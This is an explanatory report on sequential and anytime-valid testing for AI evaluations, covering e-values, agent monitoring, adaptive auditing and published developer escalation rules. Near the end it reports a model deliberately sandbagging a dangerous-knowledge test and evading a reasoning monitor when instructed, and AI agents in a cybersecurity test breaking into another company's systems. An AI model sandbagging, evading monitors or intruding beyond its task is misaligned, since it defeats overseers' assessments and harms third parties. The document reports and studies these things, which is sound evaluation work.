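An anytime-valid test needs stronger evidence than a fixed-size test at the same sample size. For normally distributed data and a two-sided 5% limit, Grünwald and colleagues show that a good e-value for a fixed sample rejects the null hypothesis at a z-score of about 2.72, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary test. Pocock's boundary for five planned looks is 2.41.

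Anytime-valid methods often produce fewer false positives than their error limit allows, which usually means lower power. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure with a 5% limit gave false positives in only 2.2% of studies. In Hait's simulations, one conservative procedure gave none in 10,000.

People who can plan when they will look at the data therefore have good reason to use group sequential designs. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that these designs dominate clinical trials, where patients are expensive and the protocol caps their number. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025), which develops confidence sequences, acknowledges that researchers who fix the sample size in advance may prefer ordinary confidence intervals.

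Supporters of e-values reply that this comparison ignores the option to continue. Ramdas and colleagues say that a tester who stops as soon as the evidence suffices needs, on average, about the same sample to detect a real effect as a fixed-size test of equal power, or a smaller one. They also think that power is often the wrong measure, because a study rarely stands alone and e-values make it easy to combine studies.

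Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, criticize group sequential schedules as rigid and say that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed-size test. In their simulation, which allowed up to about 500 observations, the fixed-size test had 90% power and a representative e-process had 44%.

Much of that gap depends on the bet. A likelihood ratio built for exactly the simulated effect would have had about 80% power in the same trial. Without the 500-observation limit, that test would always detect the effect eventually, after about 360 observations on average. But a tester seldom knows the effect in advance, and a trial with a fixed budget cannot run past its limit.

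Koning and van Meer (2025) show in *Anytime Validity is Free* how to turn any fixed-size test into an anytime-valid one that reaches the same verdict at the planned end. Suppose six of the first ten novices succeed in the 20-novice study, which flags a version at nine successes and has a type I error rate of 1%. Under the null hypothesis of a 20% success rate, the chance of at least three more successes among the other ten is 32%. That chance was 1% at the start, so it has grown 32-fold, and this growth factor is an e-value. The fixed-size test is equivalent to a bet of 1 that pays 100 if the test rejects the null hypothesis and nothing otherwise.

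If the study has to end after those ten novices, the developer can run a new study at a significance level of 32%, and the whole procedure still has a type I error rate of 1%. This works because the conditional probability averages 1% over all the ways the first study could have gone.

Holmes and Walker use the same probability to stop early. For a 5% limit, they run the final test at the 4.75% level and stop when the chance that it will reject the null hypothesis reaches about 95%. By Ville's inequality, that happens at most 4.75/95 = 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. They use simulation to find a slightly better threshold. The method loses about half a percentage point of power and needs around 20% fewer observations when the effect is real. With data from a large trial of aspirin after a stroke, it would have stopped at 7 months, well before the full results were in.

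For an expert study with a firm maximum number of novices, a group sequential design or one of these converted tests seems the better choice. E-values make more sense for automated tasks where extra observations cost little, and for evidence from several studies that nobody can plan in advance. They also help when the size of the effect is uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys that ask people to choose between profiles, with a true effect 25% larger than planned. Stopping early saved over 20% of the sample on average.

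Testers can also overestimate how much data these methods need. Companies that run online experiments often choose a sample large enough for the test to reject at the planned end, ignoring the chance that it rejects earlier. *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping* (2026) reports that a company aiming for 80% power with this rule gets 86–88%, so it plans for more data than it needs.

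### The Bayesian case against stopping rules

Many Bayesians think these corrections are unnecessary. A Bayesian starts with prior odds and multiplies them by the Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible values within each hypothesis. The decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, so it has the same probability under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio. Six successes in ten favor a 60% success rate over a 20% one by a factor of 45.6, whether the tester planned on ten novices or stopped because the result looked good. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage made this argument in the mid-20th century.

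The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this claim with simulations in 2014. He generated data from two hypotheses and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended at the same odds, the ratio of runs generated under one hypothesis to runs generated under the other was about equal to those odds, so stopping early had not distorted them.

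De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. When they fixed the effect at 0.3 standard deviations and used a popular default prior, the stated odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much too high with early stopping. A Bayesian who fully believes the prior can dismiss this result, but few believe it fully. One common prior for an unknown success rate makes values within a percentage point of 0 or 100% ten times as likely as values between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second, but most of the Bayesians they asked refused.

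Some default priors also depend on the design of the study. In one example, a researcher plans to grow 40 pots of wheat but checks the results after 23. The usual prior for this analysis changes with the number of pots and their fertilizer doses, so it is unclear which version the researcher should use to decide whether to stop.

Part of the dispute comes from different meanings of "handling" early stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three: the answer doesn't depend on the stopping rule, the stated odds are accurate on average, or the type I error rate stays within its limit. A Bayes factor always satisfies the third when the null hypothesis is a single value, because it is then an e-process.

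When the null hypothesis covers a range, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the developer defines "safe" as any success rate from 0 to 20%, treats all those rates as equally likely, and tests this hypothesis against a rate of 60%. The average safe rate is 10%, so a first success multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a first failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. For a safe version with a rate of exactly 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 1.56, which is above 1, so this Bayes factor is not an e-value. Grünwald and colleagues restore the guarantee by choosing the prior within the null hypothesis that comes closest to the alternative, which here puts all the weight on 20%.

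Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, welcome optional continuation but point out that when a tester multiplies e-values from successive studies, only the first can be interpreted as a coherent Bayes factor. The product may therefore be hard to interpret as a Bayesian belief.

A developer needs both a limit on false alarms and the probability that a flagged version is dangerous, because a 5% limit doesn't determine that probability. If the prior odds that a version is dangerous are 1 to 19, an e-value of 20 from a likelihood ratio raises them only to about even.

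### Monitoring an AI agent step by step

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps such as searching, calculating or running code. A second model, called a verifier, scores each step. The scores are often useful, but a cutoff on them doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, especially when the user checks after every step.

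E-valuator's null hypothesis is that the agent's run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. After each step, the method estimates how many times more probable the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. It learns this ratio from past runs with known outcomes, using a logistic regression for each step.

If the ratio were exact, the user could stop a run when the ratio reached 1/*α*, and Ville's inequality would limit the probability of a false alarm to *α*. The inequality may not hold for an estimated ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data. They take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest ratio each reached, and choose a threshold that few of those ratios exceed, with a margin for sampling error. Like the cutoffs for known dangerous versions, this threshold needs enough examples.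 With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 765.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three agents. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a limit of 40% on false alarms:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
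|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on every dataset and caught more failing runs than any other method that did so. The threshold from Ville's inequality exceeded the limit on HotpotQA and on the mathematics dataset MATH, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios.

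Stopping bad runs early also saved computation. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, the units of text a model processes. Methods that used the verifier's scores directly needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator's saving is modest for a 14% loss of accuracy, and a user who cares mainly about correct answers might not accept it.

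The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so a new agent or a different kind of task would require fresh data. It also protects successful runs, while a developer watching for dangerous behavior would mainly want to limit misses. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can limit misses instead by swapping the hypotheses. The developer would then need at least 116 recorded runs of the dangerous behavior to limit misses to 5%, but may have very few.

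## Letting earlier results choose the next test case

The methods described so far mostly use early results to decide when to stop testing, but these results can also guide what to test next. A developer that sees two dangerous answers about one laboratory technique will probably want to ask more about that technique. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, saw a major advance under way in the development of a theory that let both the size and the composition of a sample depend on the observations. Chernoff, in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, treats ordinary sequential analysis as a slightly degenerate case of this theory, in which the experimenter can only repeat the same experiment or stop.

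How freely a tester can choose the next case depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who only wants to prove that a failure exists can follow hunches, but the results are then of little use for estimating an average, because that requires knowing the probability of every choice.

### Why the raw count misleads

In use, the earlier model gives dangerous answers to 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of laboratory requests. Laboratory requests make up a tenth of its use, so the overall rate is 2.9%. If a tester notices some dangerous laboratory answers and from then on draws 80% of test requests from that category, on average 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2% of the answers to those test requests will be dangerous, more than five times the true rate.

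The tester can repair this by weighting each answer by its category's share of use divided by its share of the test. A laboratory answer gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 and an ordinary one gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted average is then

0.8 × 20% × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1% × 4.5 = 2.0% + 0.9% = 2.9%.

The tester can change the 80% after every answer, because each weighted answer is still correct on average, whatever the earlier answers were. But the tester has to set the probabilities before each draw and give every kind of request some chance of being selected.

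Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a weighted estimator for the same reason. They point out that random sampling is also unbiased, so choosing the cases helps only if it reduces the variance. In the example, choosing the cases increases the variance, so the tester needs about 50% more answers than with random sampling. This is because a dangerous ordinary answer turns up rarely and then counts 36 times as much as a dangerous laboratory one.

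Very small probabilities make this worse. The method in *Generative Active Testing* (2026) picks a cluster of similar questions and then a question within it, so two small probabilities multiply. On a set of medical questions, the weighted estimate had an error of 0.00531, compared with 0.00166 for the biased plain average. The bias happened to be small there, but a tester looking for failures cannot count on that.

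### Using earlier models to pick questions

A developer that tests many similar versions of a model already has a lot of information about its test questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' right and wrong answers to estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed bank of questions. The method describes each model by a short list of numbers for its abilities and each question by a matching list for what it requires. The match between the two lists gives the probability that the model answers correctly. The method first assumes that a new model has the average abilities of the earlier ones, then updates this estimate after every answer.

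Early in the test, the method favors questions that reveal the most about the new model's abilities, and later it favors those whose outcome is hard to predict. If *p* is the predicted chance of a correct answer, the ideal selection probability is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a question at 50% is about five times as likely to be selected as one at 99%. This is the Neyman rule with each question as its own category. A small share of uniform sampling gives every question some chance of being selected.

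Each answer then yields an estimate of the accuracy on the whole bank:

average prediction + (result − prediction for this question) / (*N* × *q*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *q* is the probability of choosing this one, and the result is 1 or 0. Suppose the bank has 10,000 questions, the average prediction is 70%, and the method picks a question with a prediction of 60% and a selection probability of 1 in 5,000. A wrong answer gives 0.7 − 0.6/2 = 40%, and a right one gives 0.7 + 0.4/2 = 90%. The final estimate is the average over all the answers, and it is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

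Wu and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. The two question banks had about 12,000 and 9,600 questions. With complete histories, the method needed a quarter to a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. For example, 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. The method was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best of several simpler methods, even though Wu and colleagues picked that competitor in hindsight. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

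Much of this gain seems to come from the predictions, since the uniform sampling in the comparison used none. Wu and colleagues also gave the same predictions to the earlier method of Zrnic and Candès, which goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to ask each one. The new method gave narrower intervals than the older one when it could ask less than about 10% of the questions in the bank, but wider intervals with larger question budgets. The best version of the older method chose questions nearly uniformly.

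The gain also shrinks when the new model is unlike the old ones. The method was 2.6 times as efficient as uniform sampling for the quarter of models whose answers were hardest to predict, compared with 5.4 times for the easiest quarter. When it had no earlier results on the question bank and relied only on how similar the questions were to those in another bank, it was at most 1.32 times as efficient. A version with a new dangerous ability would probably be hard to predict from its predecessors, so a developer should expect the smallest savings on the models that worry it most.

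Small changes to the procedure can also break the guarantee. For example, a tester might drop questions once the model has answered them, to avoid repeating questions. The real selection probabilities then differ from the ones in the formula. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the intervals failed to contain the true accuracy much too often at moderate and large budgets.

### When uniform sampling does as well

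Wu and colleagues' interval is valid only if the budget is fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar extend the idea to confidence sequences, which let the developer stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They compare uniform sampling with a rule that picks the questions expected to provide the most evidence against both ends of the current interval, and with two mixtures that also try to improve the predictions.

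They simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions. One resembled the historical models, and the others had a different accuracy or a different pattern of strengths. No selection rule was best for all five, and uniform sampling combined with a betting method was competitive in every case. Small differences between the rules mean little with only 16 runs for each kind of model, but the analysis suggests two reasons why the more sophisticated rules did not clearly outperform uniform sampling.

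Prediction errors affect Hsu and Shekhar's two types of confidence sequence differently. The first type uses a likelihood ratio based on the predictions, so wrong predictions amount to betting on the wrong alternative, and the evidence grows more slowly. The second is based on betting on the weighted estimate, which stays unbiased, so wrong predictions mainly add noise. When Hsu and Shekhar deliberately added errors to the true probabilities, the likelihood-ratio intervals widened more.

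The other cause is very uneven selection, which mainly hurts the betting method. As before, each bet multiplies the capital by 1 + *λ*(*x* − *m*), but *x* is now the weighted estimate from one question. A question with a tiny chance of selection has a huge weight, so *x* could fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, and *λ* has to be small enough to keep the capital from going negative even then. For a candidate accuracy *m* of 50%, uniform sampling allows a *λ* of up to 0.67. If some questions can come up only through a 5% share of uniform sampling, the limit is 0.049, about a fourteenth of that. This limit applies to every bet, including those on questions with ordinary weights. In a simulation where the selection rule used the true probabilities, which eliminated prediction error, the betting method still did much worse with uneven selection than with uniform sampling.

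Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found something similar when they reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the post-election survey. The original rule mixes equal parts of uniform sampling and sampling by the model's uncertainty. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals on the survey, and comparable or often narrower ones on three other datasets. Sfyraki and Wang's analysis suggests that unreliable uncertainty estimates, the obvious explanation, may be only part of the reason. But their theory covers only selection rules that ignore the item being considered, so it cannot explain why taking the item into account fails to help.

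Uniform sampling with good predictions therefore seems a sensible default for estimating an average. A developer can add selective sampling if a trial on earlier versions shows that it helps.

### Betting that a failure exists

An average can look fine while one kind of request goes badly wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study an auditor, human or automated, who hunts for such a weakness. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of cases, 5% in their experiments, and has an average score below a target. They then test two null hypotheses on the same data:

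- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it establishes a failure.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of *m* cases, this auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups and stay with them. Rejecting it means that the system passes the audit.

At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup based on all the results so far, draws a case from it at random and scores the system's answer. The score updates an e-process, the running measure of evidence from the previous section. Suppose the target is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroup gets only 50%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the e-process by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33, and each right one by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59. Five wrong answers in ten cases raise it from 1 to 29, above the limit of 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm.

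If the null hypothesis is true, the model scores at least 85% on every subgroup the auditor could pick. The auditor therefore can't expect to profit from the bet, however they choose the subgroup, and doesn't need to record selection probabilities, as someone estimating an average would.

The auditor has to draw test cases at random from a large enough subgroup. Failing a handpicked trick question doesn't show that a system misses the target, because a system that meets the target in every subgroup still gets some individual questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that when auditors write their own cases, a failure they find may belong to a subgroup smaller than the 5% threshold.

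An auditor usually needs time to find a weak spot, and a bet that starts with the first case loses capital in the meantime. If the first 20 answers are all correct, the capital falls to about 0.00002. If the auditor then finds a subgroup with 50% accuracy, the capital takes about 40 more cases to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the starting capital among bets that begin at different times. A bet that begins with case 21 and has a hundredth of the starting capital can reach 20 on its own after about 23 cases. They also let the auditor estimate the subgroup's accuracy from earlier answers instead of fixing it at 50%.

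### Why a pass has to wait

Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test's probability of passing any system before case *m* is at most the test's allowed error rate. If that rate is 5%, even a system that deserves to pass has at most a 5% chance of passing early.

The proof compares two situations that are identical through case *m* − 1. In the first, the audit should end in a pass. In the second, the auditor picks only failing subgroups from case *m* onward, so a pass would be an error and has a probability of at most 5%. Because the situations don't differ until case *m*, a pass before then is equally likely in both, so its probability in the first is also at most 5%.

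After that, the auditor can start a new bet that the chosen subgroups meet the target. If the bet is on an accuracy of 95%, each right answer multiplies the capital by 0.95/0.85 = 1.12, so it takes 27 right answers in a row to reach 20. With a budget of 40 and counting from case 40, the earliest possible pass is at case 66. Three wrong answers at the start would have been enough to establish a failure.

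The theorem applies to this setting, where a pass is a claim about what an adaptive auditor would go on to find. It doesn't contradict Wald's test, which can clear a version after 27 failed tasks. Wald's tasks all come from one fixed source, so early results are evidence about later ones, but an adaptive auditor may find the weakness with the next task they choose.

The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the developer can test each at the 5% level without splitting the 5% error rate between them. But both can be false, so a system with a failure mode can pass without any statistical error if the auditor's strategy never settles on that failure mode.

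### What the simulated and clinical audits found

Zhou and colleagues first simulated audits with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They assigned right and wrong answers at random, with a target accuracy of 85%. In three versions of the simulated system, accuracy in chemistry was below the target: 25–40% in the worst version, 50–75% in the next and 60–77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no failure mode. The budget was 40 cases, and each of 100 audits could use up to 250.

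An adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after every answer to predict where the system would fail. It found failures much more often than auditors that fixed their plan in advance. The most powerful test divided its capital among starting times and estimated the accuracy as it went. An auditor told where the failure was could confirm it in as few as 15–25 cases, which shows that much of the testing goes into finding the failure.

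The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were correct as statements about those auditors, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was sound. When there was no failure mode, every method usually passed the system, but the adaptive auditor needed many more cases because it kept choosing the areas that looked weakest.

The simulated search was fairly easy because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. Dangerous behavior that appears only with a rare kind of prompt could fall below the 5% threshold, and neither hypothesis would then cover it.

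The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to check. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the target of 83%. Testing only this average would have missed the 11 categories that fell below the target, the worst of which was at 58%.

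The auditor saw the text of the notes and the instructions for each category, but not the system's accuracy in each. It still learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between how often it sampled a category and the system's accuracy there. The test that had worked best on GPQA was again the most powerful, and only an auditor who knew some weak categories in advance needed fewer cases. Zhou and colleagues report that, across their experiments, some tests reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

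### How to tell whether an auditor is strong

A failure found this way counts against the system however weak the auditor is, but the value of a pass depends on how likely the auditor was to find a failure. Suppose 20% of systems have a failure mode, and systems without it always pass. If the auditor finds 90% of failures, a system that passes still has a 2.4% chance of having the failure mode. If the auditor finds only 30%, the chance is 15%, not much lower than the 20% before testing.

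Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out failure modes as the number of test cases grows without limit, provided the auditor's strategy always ends up on a failing subgroup when one exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where the system fails can meet this condition. But this guarantee is of little use in an audit of 40 cases. If the auditor draws those cases at random, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population will supply two of them on average, but none 13% of the time.

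They leave how to measure an auditor's strength to future work. One practical method is to plant failures of known size in test systems, as their GPQA simulation does, and count how many the auditor finds within the budget. As with a screen's miss rate, the auditor must find all of 59 planted failures to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of failures of that kind. The developer should plant small, well-hidden failures, since large ones would make almost any auditor look good, and should not tell the auditor where they are.

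Planted failures can only be of kinds someone has thought of. To learn about other kinds, the developer can have a second auditor use different methods to search the systems that the first one passed, though both auditors may still miss the same kinds.

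## The escalation rules AI developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding when an AI model needs closer testing or stronger safeguards. Like the designs in earlier sections, most of these rules use low-effort checks to decide where to run more demanding ones. The rules leave much more to the judgment of the people who apply them than those designs do.

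### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels of danger for each. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

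The screening test is a set of automated "Scalable Evaluations" that OpenAI runs on every covered model before release. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a cutoff that OpenAI chooses in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score reaches its cutoff, the group may conclude that the model is below both levels and recommend no further action. It can also declare that the model has reached a level, or ask for a "Deep Dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out the dangerous ability. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

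A Deep Dive is therefore a confirmatory test that the group may skip even after a positive screen. Skipping it causes no misses if the group then treats the model as dangerous, as it would for the highest scores in a design with two cutoffs. But OpenAI doesn't specify which scores lead to which decision, and it bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Models that score below the cutoffs may never get an expert study. OpenAI plans periodic Deep Dives to validate its automated tests, and these could serve as an audit of the models the screen has cleared. OpenAI doesn't say how often it will run them or whether it will choose the models at random.

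The framework calls for tests with high precision and high recall but doesn't give a number for either. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. OpenAI would struggle to measure sensitivity at the Critical level because it has rated only one model Critical, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Even if a test flagged that model, the 95% lower confidence bound on the test's sensitivity would be only 5%.

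OpenAI has since written a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The companion document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It has the same two stages, but OpenAI is more explicit about what the results mean. Some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them doesn't prove the model has it. In other words, OpenAI regards these tests as sensitive but not very specific.

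OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold, without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule this out. This follows the logic of a rule-out test, but OpenAI sets no limit on the probability of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. It does promise to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification.

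### Google's three stages

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no countermeasures. Google gives a new frontier model a full assessment before its first external release, without screening it first, but may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

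Google's screening begins with later versions of the same model. After a round of post-training, the later phase of training, Google checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially, using information such as its size and general benchmark scores. Google may also run light-weight versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for specific threats. It carries out a new full assessment only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes that this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

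Because both conditions have to hold, a miss at any stage is enough for this part of the process to fail, and general benchmarks could be the weakest stage. A version that has improved at one dangerous skill may score about the same on them as its predecessor, and no later test would then catch the change.

The full assessment uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting experts as needed, and prepares a response, usually centered on stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead update the alert threshold. It may also adjust thresholds or test more often if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small.

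Raising an alert threshold after a model has reached it can be risky. In the earlier example of a growing capability, concern began at a score of 50%, and an alert threshold near 29% kept the probability of a miss at 1%. Suppose a version scores 33%, the experts judge this to be well below 50%, and the developer raises the threshold to 35%. A later version that scores just under 35% then has a 23% chance of reaching 50% before its next test. The experts were right, but a gap that size can close between tests. Raising the threshold is justified only if the experts have learned something new, for example that capability is growing more slowly than expected or that the test overstates it.

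### Anthropic's strong arguments

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This required distance is also a safety buffer, but it has no stated size.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It instead recommends that developers whose models reach a capability threshold make a strong argument for safety. For models that could help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

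The developer therefore has to provide evidence of safety only after it decides that the model has reached the threshold. These are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own commitments include publishing Risk Reports on its models. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2.

Some of the thresholds are quantitative. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic compares the new pace both with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective computing power, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold one. But both rates are uncertain estimates, and the threshold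 doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to conclude that the pace has doubled.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses many of its conclusions as verbal probabilities. For example, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment (harmful goals or behavior the developer did not intend). The report also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

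| Rule | First check | What leads to closer testing | What clears a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Automated tests | A request from the Safety Advisory Group | Scores below the cutoffs and the group's judgment |
| Google | For later versions, a check for new capabilities | A change that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk | A full assessment that finds no critical level |
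| Anthropic | None specified in advance | The developer's judgment | Being below the thresholds, or a strong argument for safety |

None of the three companies attaches a maximum rate of misses or false alarms to these steps.

### Where the cutoffs come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows how OpenAI applies its framework. To decide whether Astra was at the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge. It set the cutoffs for three tests at roughly the 80th percentile of human experts' scores and the cutoff for the fourth at the experts' consensus score.

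| Test | Questions | Experts | Cutoff | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's training leads it to refuse some dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. With this adjustment, Astra was above three of the four cutoffs instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the tacit knowledge test, 16 of its 54 credited answers were refusals or partial answers. The adjustment helps prevent misses, but it also makes a cautious model look capable, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

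The cutoffs are imprecise because so few experts took the tests. If OpenAI had drawn its 12 scientists at random from a large population of such experts, there would be a 7% chance that all 12 scored below the population's true 80th percentile, and a 7% chance that at least five scored above it. The cutoff of 36.4% could therefore be well below or well above the true percentile.

Astra's scores have sampling error too. On the published protocols, its adjusted score of 45.4% is 1.8 standard errors below the cutoff. If the cutoff were exact, this would be just enough to clear the model in a rule-out test with a 5% limit on misses. But the cutoff is estimated from 19 scientists, and allowing for that uncertainty could easily reverse the result.

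The cutoffs for the Critical level have even less support. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new, such as predicting how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. It says that setting cutoffs for the new tests is difficult and calls its choices preliminary. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra reached none of the cutoffs, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

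OpenAI flagged Astra at the High level without waiting for more laboratory studies, so an error there would be a false alarm. It cleared Astra at the Critical level because of low scores, so an error there would be a miss. The Critical decision therefore depends much more on the tests' sensitivity, which nobody has measured. Astra scored far below some of these cutoffs, so small errors in the cutoffs are less likely to have affected the result.

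A model could also score low on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that sandbagged covertly. These results don't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. But sandbagging could lower a model's scores on every automated test at once, and it might also cause an expert study to miss the ability being tested.

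### How OpenAI settled the Astra question

The case for putting Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity was much stronger. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

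On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It began to monitor Astra's use of tools in training and testing, and paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted three days later that OpenAI had not made a final determination.

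In a related incident, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, the consequences of the false alarm would have included delays and monitoring.

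On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final decision that Astra met the Critical definition. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it was the first model to do so. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, and released the model on September 3 with limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

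Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

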